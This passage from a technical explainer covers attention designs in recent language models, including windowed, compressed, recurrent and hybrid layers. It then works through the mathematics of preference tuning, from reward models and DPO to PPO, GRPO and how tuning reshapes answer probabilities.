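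Google's tests for Gemma 3 found almost no loss from the windows, but MiniMax found a loss on long texts. It took a model with full attention and continued its pretraining with windows in some of the attention. The converted model matched the original on general knowledge and mathematics. On a test of finding the most common words in a text, both models scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the original scored 90 and the converted model 72. In *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, MiniMax (2025) suggests as one explanation that heads specialised in retrieval form early in pretraining and that later training hardly changes them. If so, some of the loss came from the conversion, and a model trained with windows from the start might do better.

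DeepSeek-V4 shrinks its cache by merging neighbouring tokens. Some layers turn every 128 tokens into one entry and read all of these entries. The other layers compress less and read only a selection of their entries. Both kinds keep recent tokens uncompressed. Together with lower numerical precision, this reduces the cache for a million-token text to about 2% of the common configuration's, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The model loses some detail about individual older tokens. As Raschka points out, DeepSeek published no test that isolates the effect of compression on quality. The model's good results also depend on better data and other changes.

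### The return of recurrence

Recurrent layers bring back the idea that the transformer had discarded, a summary of fixed size that the model updates with every token. Their update rule is simple enough for training to process many tokens in parallel, so they avoid the worst problem of the older networks. In Kimi Delta Attention, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI uses in most layers of its model Kimi K3, each head keeps a matrix $S$. The rule given in *Stuck on "A"* (2026) can be written as two steps, followed by the head's output:

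$$S' = S_{t-1}\,D_t, \qquad S_t = S' + \beta_t\,(v_t - S' k_t)\,k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\,q_t$$

The matrix works as a lookup table that returns a value for a key. The first step scales down the old contents using $D_t$, a diagonal matrix of factors between 0 and 1. The second step looks up $S' k_t$, the value that the scaled table returns for the new key $k_t$, and moves it towards the new value $v_t$. The number $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, controls how far it moves.

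In a small example, keys have two components, values are single numbers, and the head uses full overwriting with no fading. The head first stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0), which makes $S$ equal to (10, 0). It then stores the value 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8), and $S$ becomes (7, −4). A query equal to the second key correctly returns 1, but a query equal to the first returns 7 instead of 10, because the two keys overlap and storing the second value altered the first. A KV cache would keep both pairs intact.

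At most 128 keys of length 128 can avoid overlapping, so in a text of more than 128 tokens some keys must overlap. If the values also have length 128, the matrix has 16,384 entries, as many as the cached keys and values of 64 tokens, and it doesn't grow with the text.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measured the effect by hiding items in a text and testing whether models could retrieve them. On the easiest of four tests, with 2,000 tokens of text, ordinary attention and Kimi Delta Attention both scored 99 or 100. On the fourth test, ordinary attention scored between 89 and 99 on four measures, while Kimi Delta Attention scored between 2 and 79. Its best run scored between 18 and 100, so different training can close part of the gap. But even on the easiest test, Kimi Delta Attention's scores fell to between 87 and 99 when the text was 8,000 tokens long.

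Most designers therefore combine recurrent layers with attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. According to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), the attention layers remain because recurrent layers retrieve information less precisely. The KV cache in such a hybrid still grows, but only in a quarter of the layers.

### What public models use

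*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 release records from 14 families of publicly documented models, up to 22 September 2026. All but one could be classified. A model counted as a hybrid if it combined different ways of reading the context, such as windowed attention in some layers and full attention in others. None of the 6 records from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026.

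The trend is clear, but the records aren't independent. Nine of the 17 hybrids from 2026 have recurrent layers, and six of those nine are versions of Qwen. Five other hybrids only alternate windowed attention with full attention. The researchers chose the records by hand and didn't claim the list was complete. They also dated MiniMax-M2, which uses full attention throughout, by its May 2026 report, although MiniMax released the model in October 2025. Moving it to 2025 would change the last two counts to 9 of 26 and 17 of 26, making the rise slightly steeper.

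Tan and colleagues also looked at eleven models near the top of a ranking of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nine were hybrids, and five of these had recurrent layers. Of the other two, K2-Horizon used grouped-query attention in every layer, and GLM-5.3 used sparse attention throughout. All eleven kept some form of explicit retrieval from earlier text, so none relied on a recurrent summary alone. This doesn't prove that retrieval accounts for their high ranking, because the models also differ in size, data and training.

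Some model families have returned to full attention after using alternatives. MiniMax released hybrids in January and June 2025 with seven recurrent layers for every layer of full attention. The first design matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale MiniMax found clear deficits in multi-step reasoning. It fixed these deficits as measured by its own proxy metric, but couldn't be sure that the metric would still track real performance in bigger models. M2 therefore went back to full attention. Its successor, M3, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Mistral used sliding windows in its first model in 2023 and uses full attention in its recent ones.

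All of this evidence concerns public models. The inventory includes no GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google largely keep the architectures of their leading closed models secret. Those closed models may follow the same trends, but nobody outside the companies can check.

### Do the changes help?

Companies usually change the data, the size and the architecture together, so the popularity of a component is weak evidence that it helps. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a more controlled test. They trained a baseline model with 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions of it on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. They compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, and trained the baseline three times to see how much the score varies by chance.

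Because about one of the 19 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, Zhao and colleagues divided the threshold by 19. Only Softpick (49.2%) and HybridNorm (49.0%) still scored significantly above the baseline (48.3%), and five modifications scored significantly below it. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm's training broke down in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to HybridNorm normalising after the feed-forward sub-layer, much as the 2017 design did, which is known to be unstable in deep networks.

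Ordinary softmax weights have to sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, and attention heads often put the surplus on the first token. Softpick removes this constraint by subtracting $1/n$ from each of the $n$ weights and replacing negative results with zero. Weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.332, 0 and 0, and if all three positions match equally badly, all the weights become zero. Another remedy is a gate that can shrink a head's output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Kimi K3 and several Qwen models have such gates, but in the test at 1.2 billion parameters, a gate combined with normalised queries and keys gained only 0.3 points, which is within the range of chance.

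The worst modification gave each position an independent weight, so that raising one weight no longer lowered the others. Accuracy fell by 16 points, but the loss on held-out text rose by only 2.4%, so a designer who checked only the loss would have missed most of the damage.

The test used training texts of only 1,024 tokens, so it couldn't show whether modifications meant for long texts work. Most versions had only one run, and modifications that need different training settings were at a disadvantage. The baseline already had RMSNorm, rotary positions, SwiGLU and grouped-query attention, so the test can't show whether the field was right to adopt them. It does raise some doubt about the gated feed-forward layer, because an ungated alternative of the same size did at least as well. The results at 3 billion parameters also look more favorable to new ideas than the paper's title implies.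 Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size all did so again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But all seven comparisons used the same baseline run, and one unlucky run could have produced much of that gain.

Two of the modifications that did worse, both of which alter the residual stream, are now in leading models in some form. Attention residuals, which lost 6 points, give each sub-layer a weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, and according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each sub-layer takes a weighted mixture of at most nine vectors: the embedding, summaries of finished blocks and the running total of the current block. Hyper-connections, which lost 2 points and failed to train at 3 billion parameters, carry several residual streams side by side and mix them between layers. DeepSeek-V4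 has four streams but constrains the mixing so that repeated mixing can't amplify the signal uncontrollably. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified form of hyper-connections without that constraint, so its failure is only weak evidence against DeepSeek's version. The result for attention residuals is stronger evidence against Kimi K3's version, though Kimi K3 has over 2,000 times as many parameters as the test models, and the benefit may appear only in very large networks.

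### What has survived

Experimental designs such as diffusion models depart further from the 2017 decoder, but most public language models still share these properties with it:

- The model takes in one sequence of tokens, and each position can use only itself and earlier positions.
- Layers communicate by adding their outputs to a residual stream, even where a model now has several streams or selects among earlier states.
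- What a position takes from the context depends on the content of both. This holds for recurrent layers too, because they apply a query to their stored summary.
- The output is still a softmax over the whole vocabulary.
- The parameters stay fixed while the model answers. The KV cache and the recurrent summaries change with every token, but they belong to the current text.

Preference tuning can therefore affect an answer only through parameters that training has set before the request arrives.

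## How a preference reaches the weights

Suppose a prompt gives a shop's opening hours, Monday to Saturday, and asks whether the shop is open on Sunday. A language model writes two answers, "It is closed on Sunday" and "It is open on Sunday", and a labeler marks the first as better. Training has to turn this judgment into changes to billions of parameters. RLHF does this through a reward model, while DPO does it directly.

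### From a comparison to a score

A reward model is usually a language model whose output matrix has a single column $w$ instead of one per vocabulary token, so it outputs one number:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}}$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the final vector at the last token of the answer, usually the end marker. In a decoder, the causal mask lets only this position attend to both the prompt and the whole answer. If the vectors have 4,096 numbers, the new column has 4,096 parameters. All other parameters start from their values after earlier training.

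The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a labeler prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. If "closed" scores 1.2 and "open" scores 0.7, the probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The slopes are −0.38 for the first score and +0.38 for the second, so a training step raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 0.97 and the slopes are ±0.62. If the preferred answer leads by 3 points, the slopes are only ±0.05, so the pairs that affect training most are those the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Developers usually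 go through the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. The formula also discards some information about the labelers. If 62% of them choose "closed", the best-fitting score difference is 0.5, whether they all lean slightly that way or belong to two camps that disagree completely. Because each answer has a single score, the model also can't represent a circular preference, where most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

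### What the reward model inherits

Since nearly all of the reward model's parameters come from a language model, some of its leanings do too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score words from the vocabulary as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", than models built on Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love". They found the same difference in the token probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any training on preference data.

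They then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it, but a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two even then. One-word answers are an extreme test because they offer little to judge beyond the word itself. The inherited leaning may matter less when one answer is plainly wrong, and it probably matters most where the comparisons give little guidance.

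### Measured biases

Other biases come from the comparisons, or from attempts to correct them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to pick the correct solution when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

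The biases against hedging and towards agreement were more consistent. When the correct answer began by expressing uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could judge correctly, the models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

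Because the score is a dot product with the final vector, some biases are easy to remove. The researchers estimated a direction $p$ of length 1 that separates padded from concise answers, and replaced $h$ with $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$. In the older model, this cut the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on a broad set of answers. Similar corrections reduced the bias against hedging. Correcting for agreement with the user didn't work, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

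A correlation with length is not always a fault, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. It also may not explain a model's accuracy. In one test from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every model favoured the longer candidate, but adjusting for length changed accuracy by at most 0.03.

Removing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a newer reward model, subtracting points for every 100 tokens. The answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change appeared in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused them. Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Part of the explanation may be simpler,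 since hedges and explanations use tokens and the penalty discourages them directly.

### The objective and its optimum

Given a reward model, the policy should earn high scores without moving far from the reference model. For one prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward, the second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation of the best possible policy. Since $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, both sums fit under one logarithm:

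$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution over answers if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum gives one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

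$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference model with every answer reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against any other by $e^{1/\beta}$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can produce different policies.

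The formula gives the optimum but no practical way to reach it. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of them. A transformer's answer probabilities also can't be reweighted one by one, because they all depend on the same parameters, so training can only approach $\pi^*$ in small steps.

### DPO: training on the pairs themselves

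Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing $Z(x)$ by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a pair:

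$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, so the policy and the reference model together act as a reward model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both responses score zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of "It is closed on Sunday" by 2 and lowered that of "It is open on Sunday" by 3, the scores are 0.2 and −0.3 and the loss is 0.47, as in the reward model example.

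A training step moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the two scores and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)$ is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 after the changes in the example, so pairs count for less once the policy separates them. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model could degenerate.

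Because the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens add up, every token in the chosen answer gets the same positive weight and every token in the rejected answer gets the same negative weight. Both answers in the example begin with "It is". These tokens follow identical text, so their contributions cancel exactly, and the first tokens that affect the loss are "closed" and "open". DPO needs no special rule to find this point, but it can't determine which of the later differences the labeler cared about.

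In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than PPO on sentiment control, summaries and short dialogues. The mathematical equivalence, however, assumes that the Bradley–Terry model fits the labelers' preferences, and it concerns the optimum, which a finite set of pairs can't fully determine.

### One policy-gradient step

Reinforcement learning takes a different route to the same optimum. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes the answer more or less likely. The gradient can't pass from the score back through the choice of tokens, because choosing a token is a jump from one option to another. The policy gradient gets around this with the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$:

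$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. The KL penalty can be subtracted from each answer's reward.

If all scores lie between 8 and 10, this estimate raises the probability of every sampled answer, including the bad ones. Over many samples, the better answers gain probability at the expense of the worse ones, but the estimate is noisy. To reduce the noise, training subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, from each score and uses the difference, called the advantage. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so can't all rise together.

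Suppose the policy has written "It is", and the next token is "open" with probability 0.7, "closed" with 0.2 or "empty" with 0.1. It samples "closed", and the advantage is +1. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others, minus the probabilities:

$$(0, 1, 0) - (0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1) = (-0.7,\ +0.8,\ -0.1)$$

Adding this gradient to the logits (a step of size 1) changes the probabilities to about 0.39, 0.50 and 0.10. Real steps are far smaller. Supervised fine-tuning on a text in which "closed" came next would give the same gradient. The policy gradient is the ordinary prediction update applied to the model's own text and multiplied by the advantage.

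With an advantage of −1, the signs flip and the probabilities become about 0.88, 0.06 and 0.07. A negative score discourages one answer without indicating a better one, so most of the probability that "closed" loses goes to "open", which was already the most likely token but is wrong.

### From the logits to every matrix

The parameters produce the logits, so training uses backpropagation to work out how each parameter should change, starting at the output and working back through the layers.

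The output matrix comes first. If $h$ is the final vector and $u$ is a token's column in the matrix, the gradient for the column of "closed" is $0.8h$, and for the column of "open" it is $-0.7h$. The gradient for $h$ itself is

$$\delta = -0.7\,u_{\text{open}} + 0.8\,u_{\text{closed}} - 0.1\,u_{\text{empty}},$$

which turns the final vector towards "closed" and away from "open".

Every sub-layer adds its output to the residual stream, so each one receives $\delta$ directly, rescaled only by the last normalisation. Each also receives contributions from the later layers that used its output.

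In a feed-forward layer, the second matrix has one row for each inner unit. The gradient for that row is the unit's activation times $\delta$, so a token that leaves the unit inactive doesn't change its row. The gradient for the first matrix depends on the rows of the second. If an active unit's row already points along $\delta$, the step makes the unit respond more strongly to similar inputs.

In an attention head, the output projection and the value matrix learn to pass on information that points along $\delta$. The query and key matrices learn where to find it. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, and $s_j$ the amount by which that position's value, after the output projection, points along $\delta$. The slope for the attention score of position $j$ is

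$$a_j\,(s_j - \bar s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_k a_k s_k$$

The weights in the earlier attention example were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If only the second position, "Saturday" in the opening hours, has a useful value, then $s$ is (0, 1, 0) and the slopes are −0.163, +0.185 and −0.022. The head learns to give more weight to "Saturday" when the current vector and that position's vector are similar to the ones in this example.

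The gradient also reaches the vectors at the earlier positions and continues down through their layers. Attention carries information from the prompt to the answer, and the gradient follows the same connections in reverse, so a single token in the answer can change how the network processes the question. Training adds up these contributions over all positions and answers in a batch before updating the weights. Every kind of weight matrix gets a gradient, though some may change little.

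In DPO, the gradient follows the same route, starting from every token of both answers. In reward-model training, it starts only from the score at the last position, so it reaches the rest of the answer only through attention.

### PPO and the credit for each token

The reward model gives one score to the whole answer, but the policy gradient requires an advantage for every token. PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, estimates these advantages with a second learned network, the value network. At each point in an answer, this network predicts the reward still to come. A token's advantage is roughly how much the prediction changes once the token is added.

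Suppose an answer has four tokens and a final score of 1.0, and the value network predicts 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 just before each of them. Without the KL penalty, the advantages are 0.1, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.2. They add up to 0.8, the final score minus the first prediction, and most of the credit goes to the second token. In practice, PPO usually combines these one-step differences with longer look-aheads. It also deducts a KL penalty for each token.

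A round of PPO has four steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. The value network's predictions give an advantage $A_t$ for each token.
4. The policy takes a few gradient steps on these answers, usually one to four according to Lambert, and the value network learns from the rewards that actually came.

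After the first gradient step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability when the answer was written. The objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where the clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token that had a probability of 0.20 stops receiving a push once it passes 0.24. The clip doesn't limit the first step, because the ratio is then exactly 1. In the policy-gradient example, "closed" jumped from 0.20 to 0.50 in one step, and PPO would have allowed it. Clipping only works if the individual steps are small.

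### GRPO and the group average

The value network is usually another large transformer, and it is hard to train. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, usually only the last token gets a reward, while the network has to make a prediction at every token. DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), dispenses with it. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group:

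$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In GRPO, four answers with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO then uses the same ratio and clipping as PPO, and usually adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

This way of assigning credit is crude. If an excellent answer contains one false sentence, GRPO reinforces that sentence along with the rest. Two effects make the method less wasteful. First, a phrase that appears equally often in good and bad answers is pushed both up and down, and these pushes largely cancel over many samples. Second, the softmax gives a sampled token's logit a push of 1 minus the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.999 gets only 0.001, whatever the advantage of its answer. Most of the gradient therefore falls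 on positions where the policy gave several tokens substantial probability.

The averaging introduces biases of its own. Dividing by the standard deviation means that scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, so trivial differences count as much as large ones. The original version of GRPO also averages the loss within each answer, which gives a token in a 400-token answer a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. As a result, it discourages each token of a long bad answer less than each token of a short one. Most software libraries now average over all tokens in the group instead, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026). Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *DRA-GRPO* (2025), drops the division by both length and standard deviation.

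Developers can also score the intermediate steps of an answer, which assigns credit more precisely but requires someone or something to judge each step. GRPO is also common in RLVR, where a program supplies the score.

### Behaviour that the model never samples

PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, so they train on answers the policy has just written. An answer the policy doesn't write gets no score, so training can't directly reinforce it. Suppose that one in a million of the policy's answers has some excellent quality. If the policy writes one answer to each of 31,000 prompts, the number used in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the chance that at least one answer has this quality is about 3%. Even then, it is probably only one answer among 31,000, and clipping limits how far training on its batch can raise its probability.

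The policy-gradient formula gives the same result, because it weights each answer by its probability. If one token has probability $p$ and an advantage of 1, and all other tokens have an advantage of 0, the average gradient with respect to that token's logit is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.16 for a probability of 0.2 and about 0.000001 for a probability of one in a million.

GRPO has an additional problem because it learns only from differences within a group. If all the answers in a group get the same score, their advantages are all zero, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that there is then no learning signal. Even a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers is missing from about 92% of groups of eight.

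The same limit applies to bad behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in a million answers, on-policy training will almost never sample and penalise it. The behaviour may still become rarer or more common, because updates to other answers change the same parameters. Training can also build up good behaviour in stages, if partial versions that the model already produces earn higher reward.

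Demonstrations can teach the model an answer it rarely produces, because the developer supplies the answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. For a one-in-a-million token this is almost 1, about a million times the average gradient in on-policy training. InstructGPT's training started with demonstrations, which can make the desired kind of answer common enough for the model to sample during reinforcement learning.

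Off-policy pairs, written by people, another model or an earlier version of the policy, have a similar effect. DPO weights each pair by how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not by how likely the chosen answer was to begin with. At the start, every pair has the same weight, even if the policy would never have written either answer.

However, such pairs may have little to do with the mistakes the policy makes. Training on them can teach the policy to rank two texts it would never write, while leaving its common errors uncorrected. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using pairs sampled from the reference model. When those aren't available, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers, which brings it closer to the data.

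### The cost of sampling

On-policy training requires generating new answers, which is slower than scoring existing ones. A transformer can score an existing 500-token answer in one pass, but generating it takes about 500 sequential passes because each token is part of the input for the next. Each of these passes must read the parameters from memory again, which leaves the processor idle much of the time.

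Developers reduce the waste by sampling many answers in parallel, so that they can use each fetch for all of them. This doesn't reduce the number of sequential passes. If most answers in a batch have 200 tokens and one has 5,000, a system that waits for the whole batch needs 5,000 passes, most of them for that one answer. GRPO increases the number of answers by sampling them in groups, though the answers in a group can be generated in parallel.

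Sampling takes a lot of computation, which helps explain why PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. Those repeated steps make the ratio and the clipping necessary. Rafailov and colleagues, who describe sampling during training as requiring significant computation, developed DPO partly to avoid it. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its probabilities for the preference pairs once and store them. Someone still has to produce the pairs, but the same pairs can be used to train many models.

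## What tuning does to the probabilities of answers

The best policy under the penalised objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 0.5$ the multipliers are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and the products are 0.70, 1.85 and 2.73. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52.

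| | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 2) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.2 |

The last column is the exponential of the entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, and equals $n$ when $n$ answers are equally likely. Here tuning at first spreads the probability more evenly, because the reference model strongly favoured the worst answer. Tuning concentrates it on fewer answers only when $\beta$ is low.

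A fourth answer with a reward of 2 and a reference probability of one in a million would reach a probability of only about one in a hundred thousand at $\beta = 0.5$. Lowering $\beta$ further hardly helps, because answer C has the same reward and so gets the same multiplier, which leaves the fourth answer 50,000 times less likely than C. To match C's probability at $\beta = 0.5$, it would need 5.4 more points of reward.

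### Rare but never impossible

Softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step because $e^z$ is positive for every finite logit $z$, so every answer has a positive probability. Tuning can make an answer extremely rare but can't rule it out. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward 1.2 points below the alternatives lowers an answer's probability from one in ten to about one in a million, but only an infinitely negative reward would lower it to zero. This limit comes from the output layer, so better preference data can't remove it.

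In practice, systems can still produce probabilities of exactly zero, for reasons unrelated to tuning. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds probabilities below about $10^{-45}$ to zero. More importantly, many systems don't sample from the full distribution. Under top-$p$ sampling with $p = 0.9$, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches 0.9 and discards the rest. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.01, it keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.65 and 0.35. The other two tokens can't appear at that step, but anyone who runs the model themselves can turn this rule off.

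An answer can also have a positive probability and still be too unlikely for anyone ever to see. If an answer has a probability of one in a hundred thousand, a million samples will almost certainly include it. If the probability is $10^{-20}$, a billion samples a day for a century would have about one chance in three million of producing it.

### Where along an answer the probabilities move

The optimum reweights whole answers, but a transformer chooses one token at a time. Let $V(s)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference model might complete a partial answer $s$. The optimal policy then chooses the next token $y_t$ with probability

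$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s)\,\frac{V(s, y_t)}{V(s)}$$

A token gains probability if it tends to lead to better answers than the alternatives do on average. If it makes no difference to the reward, its probability stays the same. Suppose answer A begins with "No", and B and C begin with "Yes". At $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.30 to 0.87. Where B and C diverge, the probability of C's token rises from 0.17 to 0.60. Tokens at all other positions keep their old probabilities, however long the answers are. So we should expect large changes at a few positions and almost none elsewhere.

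In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had tuned with demonstrations and RLHF, answer 1,000 requests by always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, whose tuned versions had only supervised fine-tuning, gave similar results.

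These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. With 77.7% agreement, an answer of 100 tokens contains about 22 disagreements, and at any of them the base model's own choice of token might have led to a quite different answer. The comparison also uses only ranks, so a position counts as unchanged even if the top token's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.99.

*Nudging* (2024) repeats the analysis on larger models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and finds that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. The closest recent replication, *Sparse but Critical* (2026), studies RLVR rather than preference tuning. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5 with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that still works when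 top-$p$ sampling has set some probabilities to zero. This divergence was close to zero at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL, a conservative version of GRPO, and at over 83% for DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a looser clip. Even where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 90% of cases for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO.

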